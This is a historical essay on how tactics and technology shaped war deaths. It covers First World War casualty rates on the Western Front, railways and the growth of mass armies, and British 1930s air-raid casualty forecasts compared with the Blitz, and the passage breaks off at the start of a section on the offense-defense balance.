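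The German figures seem to contradict each other. Whalen calls September 1914 the bloodiest month of the war, when German units lost about 16.8 percent of their strength, compared with an average of 3 percent a month, but the table shows the highest monthly death rate in 1915. One reason is that Whalen's percentages include the wounded and missing. Another is that Germany fought major offensives against Russia in 1915. The yearly totals are also incomplete, because by 1933 officials had added about 280,000 deaths that the table does not assign to any year. If 60,000 of them belonged to 1914 and none to 1915, the two years would have the same monthly rate. That is quite possible, since more than 81,000 German soldiers went missing in August and September 1914 alone.

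Nobody is likely to settle the matter, because the casualty records are unreliable. Some German units' reports from the autumn of 1914 were incomplete or nonexistent, and most of the army's archives burned in 1944, according to Defence-in-Depth's *The First Battle of Ypres and Problem of Counting Casualties* (2014). French records are not much better for short periods. Porte, in *La difficile évaluation des pertes*, a French defense ministry article, concludes that published loss figures give only orders of magnitude. The fall in French deaths is too large for such errors to explain, but they could account for small differences between years.

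The French Ministry of Culture attributes the fall to soldiers learning to use their trenches for protection. The weapons had not become less dangerous, and exhaustion does not explain the first and largest drop well, because the French army launched major offensives throughout 1915.

The low figure for 1917 is harder to interpret. Mutinies that spring made French commanders more cautious, so fewer men attacked. But the French army kept fighting. *Using German Medical Data to Track Violence on the Western Front*, Todorov's analysis of the official German medical history, finds that the French sector still accounted for roughly 40 percent of German combat wounds in the west after the mutinies.

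### Learning to survive and learning to attack

Soldiers learned within weeks to dig in, but neither side could regularly break into a strong trench system and keep advancing until about three years later.

Defenders also had to adapt. Until the Battle of the Somme in July 1916, the German army packed its men into the front trench, where British and French guns could hit them. Because of its losses there, it thinned out the front line and kept more troops farther back. In December 1916 it adopted what historians call elastic defense. *Killing in the German Army* (Murphy 2016) describes a deep zone of outposts, bunkers and strongpoints that attackers could enter but would struggle to cross. Defenders no longer had to hold the front trench to the death and could move to better positions. As the attackers became scattered and lost, fresh troops counterattacked.

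With more automatic weapons, armies could hold the front with fewer men. A German infantry division had 24 machine guns in 1914. By 1918 it had 288, most of them light enough to move with the infantry, according to 1914-1918-online.

In early offensives the guns stopped shelling the front trench before the infantry reached it, so the defenders had time to climb out of their dugouts and set up their machine guns. The creeping barrage was meant to close this gap. Gunners moved a line of shellfire forward in short steps, often about 100 yards every few minutes, and the infantry followed as closely as they dared. If defenders stayed in their dugouts until the shells had passed, the attackers had almost reached them by the time they came out. Later in the war, gunners also learned to calculate their aim from maps and measurements instead of firing practice shots first, which let them open an attack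 without days of warning.

From 1916 the German army trained assault units to work in small squads with grenades and light weapons instead of advancing in long lines. Murphy argues that this concentrated the killing and the risk among selected men, while most soldiers served as laborers or defensive specialists. If so, average losses for the whole army are a poor measure of the danger to an assault squad.

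The British and French relied more on tanks, which could cross trenches and shield the infantry behind them. Tanks first saw combat in 1916 but did not achieve a breakthrough. Lynch recounts that at Cambrai in November 1917, about 450 tanks and six infantry divisions advanced seven kilometers, but the attack failed.

The protective methods that armies learned kept soldiers alive from day to day, but they also helped produce a stalemate. According to the French ministry's figures, about three-quarters of the army's deaths came after the first five months of the war, although the monthly death rate was much lower in that later period.

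### Why losses rose again in 1918

In 1918 both sides had better tactics than ever, but French deaths per month rose by about 70 percent from 1917, and German deaths rose as well. Better methods of attack brought armies out of their trenches and kept them fighting for longer.

The German offensives began on March 21, 1918, and pushed the line forward by up to 60 kilometers. In the first 15 days, the attackers suffered 303,450 casualties, about a fifth of the troops available, according to a count Whalen cites in 1914-1918-online. That is about 1.3 percent a day, more than twice the average daily loss in September 1914, although the two figures may not cover comparable groups of troops. Todorov used the German medical records and found that wound rates in the spring offensives were 60 percent higher than in July 1916, when the battles of Verdun and the Somme were both under way.

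The advance also took German troops away from their prepared defenses. It stalled in mid-July, with supplies lagging behind, and the Allies then attacked almost continuously until November. British casualties were very high in these months, but they included many gas cases and, in the spring, many prisoners, so deaths rose less than total casualties did.

In 1918, French soldiers died at only about a third of the 1914 rate. Unlike the men of August 1914, soldiers attacking in the open in 1918 had artillery cover and knew how to move under fire. Other things differed too, including the German army's growing weakness in the last months of the war.

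The better attacks of 1918 raised the number of French deaths each month but may have reduced the total over the whole war. Had the French army kept losing 12,500 men a month, as in 1917, its losses counting from January 1918 would have reached the actual 1918 total of 220,000 in about mid-June 1919. Allied leaders had been planning for campaigns in 1919. If the offensives prevented a war that would have lasted beyond that summer at the old rate, they saved French lives.

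### How far tactics trailed technology

The first months of the war fit the claim that tactics trailed technology. French monthly deaths more than halved once soldiers stopped crossing open ground as they had in August, even though the enemy's weapons were at least as deadly as before. Trenches provided the necessary protection, and soldiers had been digging them for centuries with cheap spades.

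Doctrinal lag explains the long failure of attacks less well. According to 1914-1918-online, senior German officers had studied the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and expected that a major European war might include periods of stalemate. They hoped to avoid a long stalemate by winning quickly. They understood much of the danger but had no reliable way of attacking once their plan had failed.

A better manual in 1914 could not have given attackers the methods of 1918, which depended on large numbers of light machine guns and mortars, on aerial photographs for the gunners and, for the Allies, on tanks. Attackers still lacked a portable radio good enough to keep them in touch with their artillery. Motor trucks had improved supply behind the lines, but much less across the shell-torn ground in front of them. The technology for defending trenches had arrived before much of the technology for attacking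 them. This offense-defense balance explains much of the stalemate, but doctrinal lag better explains why so many men died before the stalemate began.

Historians also disagree about how well the British army learned. Supporters of the "learning curve" argue that the army improved painfully from the Somme to the combined attacks of infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft in 1918. A rival explanation for the Allied victory is that German morale collapsed. Boff (2012) tests both explanations in a study of the war's last hundred days. There is good evidence of German decline, including soldiers who avoided combat or surrendered in groups, but the strength of the Allied attacks may have caused some of it.

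Casualty exchange ratios from before 1918 avoid part of this problem. A contributor to Todorov's discussion quotes figures for killed and missing that Winston Churchill published after the war, using German records. Dividing the Allied losses by the German ones on the same part of the front gives these ratios:

| Period | British losses per German loss | French losses per German loss |
|---|---|---|
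| July–December 1916 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| January–July 1917 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| August–December 1917 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The British casualty ratio improved steadily, and a German collapse in late 1918 cannot explain the improvement. The French ratio worsened slightly before it improved, which suggests that learning was uneven. Better Allied tactics may not explain all of the gains, because elastic defense required the Germans to counterattack more often, which exposed more of their soldiers. Churchill's figures are also disputed, and they count prisoners among the missing.

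### Bloch's forecast

Bloch had predicted much of this in a six-volume work published in Russian in 1898. In a conversation printed in the English abridgment a year later, he said that troops would at first attack as they had in earlier wars, with terrible slaughter. Then everyone would dig in, and soldiers would need spades as much as rifles. Battles would last for days without a clear result. He cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could hit 336 of 400 attackers crossing 300 yards of open ground, and an estimate that a successful attack needed at least eight men for every defender.

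Some professional soldiers took Bloch seriously. By his account, a council of Russian military experts found mistakes in the work but recommended it for all staff officers. They disagreed strongly with him only about the bayonet, which Bloch considered obsolete and General Dragomirov still thought decisive. Bayonets and other blades caused only about 0.3 percent of the treated wounds in the British and German armies, though hospital records miss men who died on the spot.

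Bloch was less accurate about what would follow the stalemate. He thought that one or two disasters would persuade commanders to stop attacking, and that the armies would then face each other while their economies failed. He said the future of war was "not fighting, but famine". Hunger did spread, and the German government later attributed about 763,000 civilian deaths to the Allied blockade. The Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies also fell. But the states of Europe kept their armies supplied for four years, and their generals kept attacking. On July 1, 1916, nearly two years after the first heavy losses, the British army suffered about 58,000 casualties, including 20,000 dead, according to *The Final One Hundred Days of the Western Front* (Payne, 2008).

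Bloch understood the weapons well and correctly predicted how soldiers would protect themselves from them. But he wrongly assumed that governments and generals would give up once attacks killed so many soldiers. Instead they looked for better ways to attack, and about 940,000 more French soldiers died after the first five months of the war.

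## Railways and the size of armies, 1859–1914

The armies of 1914–18 outlasted Bloch's forecast of famine partly because trains kept bringing food, shells and replacements to stations near the trenches. Railways kill almost nobody directly, but they can raise the number of deaths in a war by letting a government put more people in the field and keep them there longer.

### More soldiers, for longer

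Before railways, a large army soon ran out of food if it stayed in one place. A six-mule wagon of the American Civil War carried two tons, about half of it fodder on a long trip (Kelley 2022, *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*). Armies therefore took most of their food from the countryside and moved on when they had eaten it. The historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Supplying War* (1977) that before 1914 "armies could only be fed as long as they kept moving" (quoted in Geographical Imaginations, *War and distance*). A freight train of the period could haul 150 tons, as much as 75 such wagons, at five times their speed.

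Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested whether railways made armies bigger, using data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that the size of armies at war and the share of the population under arms rose sharply after 1859, the first year in which railways played a major part in a war. When they added the length of each country's rail network to the analysis, most of that jump disappeared, as expected if railways caused it. They found no similar jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army.

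Causation could also run the other way, if governments that wanted big armies built more railways. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting a war often nationalized their railways or influenced the routes, but with few exceptions did not build more track. The full effect also took decades to appear. The average wartime army was nearly three times as large in the nineteenth century as in the eighteenth. In the twentieth century, when armies also had motor trucks, it was 5.7 times as large as in the nineteenth.

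A bigger army can suffer more casualties even at a lower daily rate. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle between Prussia and Austria in 1866, about 24,000 of 240,000 Austrians, or 10 percent, became casualties. Defeated armies around 1812 lost about 20 percent a day, which for an army of 60,000 would be 12,000 casualties.

Railways can also save lives. Pratt (1915) reports in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest, 1833-1914* that trains took wounded men quickly to hospitals in the Italian war of 1859. But if an army doubled in size and its casualty rate stayed the same, halving the share of casualties who die would only keep the number of deaths from rising.

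### Reaching the frontier first

People disagreed from the beginning about whom railways would help. In 1833 the German industrialist Friedrich Harkort argued that a line along the Rhine would make a French crossing almost impossible. In 1842 a French deputy warned that Germany's new lines would let 400,000 men invade France. Some military writers expected little from railways, and an 1836 pamphlet claimed that troops would arrive sooner on foot.

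Early troop movements by rail seemed to support the skeptics. In 1850 Austria took 26 days to move 75,000 men about 150 miles by rail, which was no faster than marching. Prussia's mobilization that year separated regiments from their equipment and left supplies piled up at stations. But in 1851 Austria moved 14,500 men 187 miles in two days, a journey that Pratt estimates would have taken 15 days on foot. The much smaller force was easier to move, but better organization also helped, since the trains had hardly changed.

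An army going to war first had to mobilize, which meant calling up reservists and equipping its units. Then it had to concentrate those units near the frontier. Helmuth von Moltke, who became head of the Prussian General Staff in 1857, made railways central to both steps. His staff began using trains in large mobilization exercises in 1859 and set up a railway section in 1864. It assigned whole units to particular trains so that they would arrive together.

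In 1866 Prussia moved 197,000 men to its frontier with Austria in 21 days. It had five railway lines to the area, while Austria had one into Bohemia, where the main fighting took place. Moltke estimated that he could concentrate his army in 25 days and that Austria would need 45 to assemble 200,000 men. Austria began mobilizing about three weeks before Prussia but still lost the initiative.

The Prussians kept practicing mobilization, and Kelley reports that their exercises took 32 days in 1867, 24 in 1868 and 20 by 1870. An army can test a train timetable in peacetime, without the combat experience that HERO thought armies needed to assimilate a weapon.

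When war with France began in July 1870, both sides moved hundreds of thousands of men. The 1866 figures come from Kelley and the 1870 figures from Pratt.

| Movement by rail | Men | Days | Men per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, May 16–June 5, 1866 | 197,000 | 21 | 9,400 |
| France, July 16–August 4, 1870 | 300,000 | 19 | 15,800 |
| Prussia and its German allies, July 24–August 3, 1870 | 350,000 | 11 | 31,800 |

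The French started earlier, and by July 26 their railways had carried 186,620 men. The French hoped speed would make up for Germany's larger numbers. In a passage quoted by Weapons and Warfare, Van Creveld judged the French railway system better than the German one "on practically every account".

In 1870 the French army began its main rail movement eight days before the Germans but finished at about the same time, because it mobilized and concentrated its troops simultaneously. It sent regiments to the frontier before their reservists had joined them, so the missing soldiers and equipment had to follow. The Germans brought their units up to strength before moving them. By Kelley's count, they had 380,000 men ready to advance 19 days after the mobilization order of July 15.

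Nobody had overall control of the French movements. One general telegraphed from Belfort that he could find neither his brigade nor his division's commander. At Reims, railway officials had to protect the station from 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers who had lost their units and wanted to plunder the supply wagons. At Metz, the army asked for trains to move 30,000 men, canceled the order, repeated it and canceled it again. Supply officers there refused to unload wagons because they had no orders or did not know whether the troops would stay. The chief supply officer asked Paris for a million rations, although some of what he needed may already have been in wagons at the station.

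Prussia had moved a corps of about 12,000 men by rail in 1846, so it took the Prussians about 20 years to reach their 1866 performance. That matches HERO's average for doctrinal lag, but by 1866 they had mastered only moving troops to the frontier.

### Supply beyond the railhead

The railhead is the last station that supply trains can reach. Beyond it, horses had to pull everything, and the Prussian system broke down there in both wars. Kelley takes much of his evidence for this from van Creveld.

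In 1866 contractors and railway companies sent food to the Prussian army faster than anyone could unload it, and the army had given no unit the job of unloading. About 18,000 tons of supplies went to waste in railway wagons along the frontier. Moltke had taken his railway expert into the field, which left nobody in Berlin to sort out the traffic. Beyond the railheads, more than 250,000 men depended on two main roads, each able to supply only about 30,000. Many Prussians fought at Königgrätz without having eaten. Kelley suggests that hunger was one reason they did not pursue the beaten Austrians, though they also had thousands of wounded to collect.

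Before 1870 Moltke enlarged each corps's supply battalion from 292 people to 1,664. But his plan put the battalions on the last trains and then sent them along side roads, to keep the main roads clear for combat troops. One army started the war with 2,000 supply wagons and had 20 left by mid-October. Pratt reports that 2,322 loaded railway wagons stood on five lines in early September, with enough food to supply another army for 26 days. The exercises between the wars had covered the movement of troops but not of their supplies, so the army got better only at moving troops.

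The Germans won anyway, partly because they invaded a rich farming region at harvest time. Along its 200-mile route from Metz, one German army had access to about 100,000 tons of flour and a similar amount of fodder, according to van Creveld. Its men and horses consumed only 6,500 tons. German infantrymen fired an average of 56 cartridges each in the whole war, slightly fewer than they carried.

This luck ran out when the army stopped at Paris in September. About 200,000 men surrounded the city, and the French had already emptied the nearby farms. Trains from Germany brought barely half of what the besiegers needed. French fortresses blocked the lines until late September, and the French had blown up bridges and tunnels farther on, so the railway did not reach the Paris area until late November.

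The Americans had already shown how to move a railhead forward quickly. In 1864, during the advance on Atlanta, a Union construction division laid 25 miles of track in seven and a half days. Near Metz in 1870, Prussian crews took 48 days to lay 22 miles, and autumn rain damaged the line. Moltke's staff had read an American report on such units in 1866 and copied the idea, but each Prussian detachment had only a little over 100 people, compared with 777 in the American version. This was a true doctrinal lag, because the Prussians knew of a better method but had not built the organization to use it. But even a perfect railway unit could not have carried supplies from the last station to the troops.

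### Why the advantage changed sides

In the first weeks of a war, railways helped whichever side could attack before its enemy was ready. At the German rate of 1870, an opponent that assembled its army three days late would have faced about 95,000 more men. Moltke preferred building railways to fortresses and thought that one more line across the country would save two days in gathering an army. In 1866 he had to bring his forces into Bohemia in three separate armies. The Austrians might have beaten them one at a time but could not assemble quickly enough near the border.

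Once the attackers left their railhead, they had to walk. Pratt assumes that a large column marches about 12 miles a day, so it would cover 24 miles in the two days Austria took to move a division 187 miles by train in 1851. A retreating defender also moves closer to its own depots and can destroy the track behind it, which the attacker then has to repair while moving farther from its own depots. At Montebello in Italy in 1859, an Austrian general tried to crush a French force while trains kept bringing reinforcements to the French.

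Railways could help a defender only if it had reserves to move. In August 1870 the Germans trapped one of France's two main field armies in Metz, and on September 1 they defeated the other at Sedan, which left France with few trained troops to move. In 1914 the French army retreated but survived. Its commander, Joseph Joffre, moved troops by rail from eastern France to the Paris area, while the German right wing arrived on foot after marching through Belgium. The French and British then counterattacked on the Marne and forced the Germans back. Once both sides had dug trenches, an attack usually moved so slowly that the defender had time to bring in reserves by train.

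A defender that relied on railways could also lose if the enemy cut them. In 1864 the Union general William Sherman cut the last railway lines into Atlanta, and the Confederates had to abandon the city.

Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, counts railroads among the developments that helped defenders by 1914, even though Europeans increasingly believed in the attack. That is right for most of the First World War but not for a war like that of 1866, which was largely decided before the slower side could recover. Classifying railways as either offensive or defensive would therefore have been wrong for part of a war. Railways could also raise the death toll of a single war by helping both attack and defense. In 1914 they brought millions of men into contact within weeks, then carried reserves that helped prevent either side from winning quickly.

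### Whether timetables caused the war of 1914

Railways may also have made war more likely. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway timetables imposed the First World War on Europe's statesmen. General staffs had scheduled thousands of trains in advance, and a government that waited while its neighbor mobilized risked being caught unprepared. The German plan was the most dangerous because it led straight from mobilization into an invasion of Belgium, while other armies could mobilize and wait at their own borders.

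Events at the end of July 1914 seem to fit this account. Russia moved from partial to general mobilization, and on July 31 Germany demanded that it stop, according to the chronology in The Common Reader's *Causes At War*. Germany declared war the next day. That evening Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that France might stay neutral and told his chief of staff, Moltke's nephew, to send the whole army east against Russia. The younger Moltke answered that this was impossible, but Hermann von Staab, a former head of the army's railway section, later argued that the railways could have moved more than half of the army east by mid-August.

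The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that governments lost control in this way. As Robert Jervis summarizes his case in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum (2017), Trachtenberg believes that the Germans were reacting to Russian moves more than many historians admit. He also thinks that the Russians and French were deceptive about those moves, which suggests that they knew how dangerous mobilization was. On this view, political leaders chose to risk war rather than being drawn into it by train schedules.

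Other historians also stress political choice. Herwig writes in *The Marne, 1914* that no government mentioned an unalterable military timetable when it decided on war, and elsewhere that perhaps five to ten people in each country made the decision. *War Planning* describes the plans as constantly changing, sometimes with major reversals at the last minute. Leaders could also back away from mobilization. According to an account quoted in Samizdata's *the first world war almost starts 2 years early* (2012), Russian ministers demanded in November 1912 that the tsar cancel mobilization orders, and the crisis passed.

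This evidence counts strongly against Taylor's claim that timetables imposed the war. It does not show that timetables had no influence, since leaders can feel pressed for time without mentioning a train schedule. But the German army had chosen its constraints. In 1913 it had stopped updating its plan for a main deployment in the east, so by August 1914 it had only one plan ready. With a plan that let the army wait at the border, the German government would have had more time to negotiate after it mobilized.

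## Early aviation and the air-raid forecasts of the 1930s

General staffs could not rehearse the bombing of a city in peacetime, as they could a railway mobilization, so British officials forecasting air-raid deaths had little to go on except the German raids of 1915–18. The Air Staff, which planned for the Royal Air Force, used a few of those raids to derive a rule of 50 casualties per ton of bombs. In 1937 a government committee relied on that rule when it forecast as many as 600,000 deaths in 60 days of war. Bombing killed about 44,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941.

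### Fifty casualties per ton

German airships first bombed Britain in January 1915, and airplanes began a sustained campaign in May 1917. The worst raid came on June 13, 1917, when 20 bombers attacked London in daylight. They killed 162 people and injured 432 (Jones, 2015, *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*). Londoners had no proper warning system and few defenses. That summer the government improvised shelters, gave wardens whistles to sound the alarm and set up about 200 observation posts. The Germans soon switched to night raids.

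In 1924 the Air Staff divided the number of air-raid casualties by the tonnage of bombs dropped. The results appear in "The Expected Attack", a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950).

| Raids of the First World War | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|
| All raids on Britain | 16 |
| Two day raids on London, 1917 | 121 |
| Sixteen night raids on London, 1917–18 | 52 |

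The Air Staff rounded the night figure to 50, applied it to all densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

In the next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss finds several mistakes in the night figure. The Air Staff had divided 1,088 casualties by 21 tons of bombs, but a later official history put the tonnage at about 24.5. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter had caused another 28. Excluding these and using the higher tonnage gives 38 casualties per ton. A quarter of the 1,088 had died, not a third. The sample was also so small that one disaster could distort it. A bomb on a printing works whose basement served as a shelter killed 38 people and injured 85.

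### The belief in the bomber

Military theory made high casualty estimates seem plausible. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that no defense could stop a large bomber force. He expected the side that struck the enemy's cities first to win, because terrified civilians would force their government to make peace. Many people in Britain expected a "knock-out blow" of this kind. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

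Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* gives technical reasons for this pessimism. Defenders usually spotted bombers only when they crossed the coast, about 50 miles from London. From there, bombers took around half an hour to reach the city in the First World War, but only about ten minutes by 1939. Fighters that took off at the alarm had very little time to climb and find them.

As Germany rearmed, the Air Staff raised its estimate of the daily tonnage from 150 in 1934 to 644 in 1937. It thought the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons on the first day. The multiplier stayed at 50 casualties per ton, so casualty estimates rose in proportion. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier had come from.

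That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated defense planning, considered how to compensate civilians for deaths and injuries. It assumed 60 days of attack, with up to 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. At 50 casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties would require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's figure of 644. Other departments used the same arithmetic. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms.

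### What happened in 1940–41

Two of Titmuss's appendices, *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* and *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, give the figures for a comparison. The actual casualties exclude Northern Ireland, where 967 people died in 1941.

| | Forecast of 1937 | Actual, 1940–41 | Actual as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
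| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 57,000 | 158% |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 3.2 | 6% |
| Killed | 600,000 | 43,700 | 7% |
| Injured | 1,200,000 | 139,800 | 12% |

The injured in both columns include people with slight injuries. Many accounts of the bombing count only the killed and seriously injured. Applying that narrower count to the actual casualties but not to the forecast would roughly halve the actual figure and make the forecast look almost twice as inaccurate as it was.

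The committee overestimated how many bombs would fall per day but underestimated the total. German records show about 8,200 tons of high explosive aimed at Britain in October 1940, according to *The Night Offensive Against London*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of British air defense. A British estimate for that month was 6,910 tons. At 600 tons a day, the month's total would have been 18,600 tons, more than twice either figure.

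For October, the forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.5 for tonnage and about 20 for deaths per ton. The British government put that month's deaths at about 6,330, as reported in the Dominion's *Civilian Loss of Life* (1940). That is between 0.8 and 0.9 deaths per ton, while the forecast assumed about 17.

But the forecast underestimated how long the bombing would last. It assumed 60 days, and the main night offensive, known as the Blitz, lasted more than eight months. As a result, the forecast was about 50 times too high for deaths in October 1940 but only about 14 times too high for the two years together. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* finds a similar gap using more pessimistic official assumptions from about 1938 and counting only the killed and seriously injured. On those assumptions, the expected attack would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the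 Blitz but caused only about ten times as many casualties as all the bombing of the war.

The tonnage figures are uncertain. For most of this period the Air Ministry estimated tonnage from the number of German flights and an assumed load for each. German claims for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times as high as the Ministry's estimates. If the Germans were right, the tonnage forecast was more realistic than it looks, but the true casualty rate per ton was even lower. Either way, the figures support Titmuss's conclusion in *Arithmetic of Stress* that the exaggerated casualty rate was the main error.

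The forecast casualty rate was too high for two reasons. The Air Staff had measured it in London, but many of the bombs of 1940–41 fell on small towns or open country. On one night in May 1941, German crews sent to bomb Nottingham dropped their loads in fields to the east, according to *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, another of Collier's chapters. The forecast was also too high for large cities, where Titmuss puts the actual rate at 15 to 20 casualties per ton. That is about a third of the forecast, and the rate for the whole country was about a fifth of the rate in large cities. The bombs that missed the cities may therefore explain more of the error than the overestimate for the cities themselves, though the tonnage figures are too rough to settle this.

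### Why raids on cities killed fewer people than expected

Before the Second World War, British officials had evidence that a city's casualty rate could fall. In March 1938, raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, and Britain's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted the resulting rate of 72 casualties per ton. In mid-1939 the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole Spanish Civil War. According to these, 730 tons were dropped on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties per ton, almost exactly the rate British cities later experienced.

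The March raids had drawn attention partly because they were so deadly, so a lower average was to be expected even if nobody in Barcelona had learned anything. Titmuss could not determine whether all the interested planners saw the new figures. Applying them to 36,000 tons of bombs would have reduced the forecast from 1.8 million casualties to about 620,000. That is still more than three times the actual number for 1940–41, because the new rate also came from a city.

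Titmuss argues that no constant rate of casualties per ton could have lasted under such heavy bombing. As people fled, died or went to hospitals elsewhere, each new bomb would fall among fewer of them. In London in early 1941, casualties per ton ranged from 2.9 in areas with fewer than five people per acre to about 20 in areas with more than 40. Even a short move could greatly reduce the risk, since the outermost boroughs of inner London had about a third as many casualties per 1,000 residents as the central ones.

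Belfast had seen little bombing before two heavy raids in the spring of 1941. Within weeks of the first, many residents had left, and others had learned to take shelter as soon as the sirens sounded. Collier writes that the second raid caused only about a quarter as many casualties as the first, though the raids may also have differed in other ways.

In London, much of the adaptation seems to have come before the Blitz. *The Blitz* gives 6,968 deaths in Britain for September 1940, or roughly one for each ton of high explosive that the Germans aimed at London that month. The rate was already far below 17 per ton before Londoners had much practice, but the government had had a year to build shelters, enforce a blackout and move children to the country. A massive attack in September 1939 might have killed many more people per ton, although Germany then lacked the bombers for the attack that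 British planners feared.

Fighters and radar helped by making German losses in daylight attacks too heavy. By 1939, coastal radar had raised the warning time to 30–40 minutes. Once the Germans switched mainly to night raids, fewer people were in crowded offices and streets when the bombs fell. The Ministry of Home Security found that day raids in 1940–43 caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton than night raids. The gap had been much wider in 1917–18, with 121 casualties per ton by day and 52 by night. Londoners' growing experience may explain part of that earlier gap, but there were only two day raids, so it could also be chance.

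Britain's night defenses also lagged. On November 14, 1940, about 450 bombers reached Coventry. British fighters flew 125 sorties that night and shot down none of them. According to The London Gazette (1948), all six squadrons with airborne radar were still flying the Blenheim in early November, and it was too slow for the work. By the spring of 1941, with faster aircraft and better ground control, night fighters were intercepting many more bombers. But during the worst months, shelters and evacuation protected civilians more than night air defenses did.

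Officials worried so much about mass death that they neglected homelessness. Titmuss estimates that bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed. The casualty multiplier also left out indirect deaths. Titmuss counts about 6,500 extra fatal accidents among children and old people in the early years of the war, including falls in the blackout and drownings in emergency water tanks.

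### Bombers that could not find or survive their targets

Armies had the machine gun before they had a doctrine for it, but the doctrine for bombing came before air forces had bombers that could carry it out. The RAF spent the years between the wars preparing to win by bombing, but in 1941 most of its crews could not find their targets in the dark.

The evidence came from cameras mounted under the aircraft. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared 633 photographs with the crews' reports. The Butt Report, circulated in August 1941, found that only one in three of the aircraft whose crews believed they had attacked the target had come within five miles of it. The figure was one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's smoky industrial heartland, and one in 15 on nights with a new moon. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so a crew that came within five miles of its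 target could still have missed an entire town.

This lag saved German lives. *The Blitz* estimates that British bombing killed about 950 people in Germany in 1940 and 4,000 in 1941, or one for every ten metric tons of bombs, while German bombing killed one person in Britain for every 1.3 metric tons. A bomber force that has not learned to use its weapon can kill fewer people while also doing little for its own side.

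In April 1942, eight months after the Butt Report, raids on Essen, Cologne and other cities were still as inaccurate as before, according to the Canadian official history. The RAF responded partly by choosing bigger targets, and from February 1942 its main aim was to attack whole cities and the morale of the people in them. Radio navigation aids and specialist crews who marked the target with flares then allowed the RAF to concentrate hundreds of bombers on one city.

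American air commanders chose to bomb by day, when crews could see their targets. They expected tight formations of heavily armed B-17s to defend themselves without fighter escorts. On August 17, 1943, they sent 376 bombers to attack ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory at Regensburg, and lost 60. On October 14 they sent 291 to Schweinfurt and lost another 60, with about 600 men on board. That was about 21 percent of the force, compared with about 4 percent per raid for RAF Bomber Command in 1942. At the October rate, a crew had an even chance of surviving three missions and almost no chance of completing a 25-mission tour.

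The Germans had lost many bombers in large daylight raids in 1940, so the Americans could have known the danger. But no fighter available in numbers in 1943 could fly to Schweinfurt and back with the bombers. As with the failed attacks of 1915–17, doctrine and equipment each caused some of the delay. The two are hard to separate here because commanders who expected bombers to defend themselves had less reason to demand a long-range escort. After October the Americans largely stopped unescorted deep raids until long-range fighters arrived in the winter.

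### When bombing became as deadly as the forecast

Long-range escorts saved bomber crews, but they also exposed more of Germany to attack. According to the Government of Canada history, American fighters so weakened the German air force that by late 1944 some people were urging the RAF to bomb by day as well. At night, the RAF had learned to overwhelm the defenses by sending its bombers in a dense stream. It had also learned to mix explosives, which broke open roofs and windows, with incendiaries, which set fire to what was inside.

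In Hamburg in July 1943, this method produced a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air at gale force. Shelters that protected people from explosions could still kill them by filling with heat and carbon monoxide. The Hamburg raids killed between 35,000 and 40,000 people in little more than a week. Airminded puts the dead at Dresden in February 1945 at about 30,000, though a commission of historians appointed by the city later found at most 25,000.

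The deadliest conventional raid of the war hit Tokyo on the night of March 9–10, 1945. American B-29s had achieved little by bombing Japan from high altitude with explosives. That night, 279 B-29s flew in low and dropped about 1,665 tons of bombs, nearly all incendiaries, on crowded districts of wooden houses. The official count was 83,793 dead and 40,918 injured, though many historians think more than 100,000 died. Even the official count works out to 75 casualties per ton, 50% more than the British multiplier, and 50 deaths per ton, three times what the Air Staff had assumed. Casualties per ton stopped being a useful measure after the two atomic bombs dropped in August, which killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki by the end of the year.

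These raids were exceptional. The Allies dropped roughly 1.4 million tons of bombs on Germany and killed perhaps 350,000 civilians, or about one for every four tons. Many of those bombs fell on railways, oil plants and cities already in ruins. The death toll was high mainly because the Allies dropped so many bombs.

The Air Staff mistakenly treated casualties per ton as a property of the bomb. It had measured the rate on people who were new to air raids and had little protection, and they and their government then had more than 20 years to prepare. The forecast encouraged some of their precautions, which explains part of its error. But preparation could not guarantee that the rate would stay low, because the attackers were adapting too. Anyone who assumed in 1941 that the British cities' rate of 15 to 20 casualties per ton was constant would have underestimated the rate in Tokyo by a factor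 of four or five, a bigger error than the Air Staff had made about the British cities.

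## The offense-defense balance as a predictor of deaths

The Air Staff tried to forecast deaths from a property of a weapon. Political scientists who write about the offense-defense balance have usually wanted to explain why wars start. To predict deaths from the balance, a forecaster has to choose how to measure it, then work out how it affects the number of people exposed, their daily casualty rate and the length of the fighting.

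### What the balance measures

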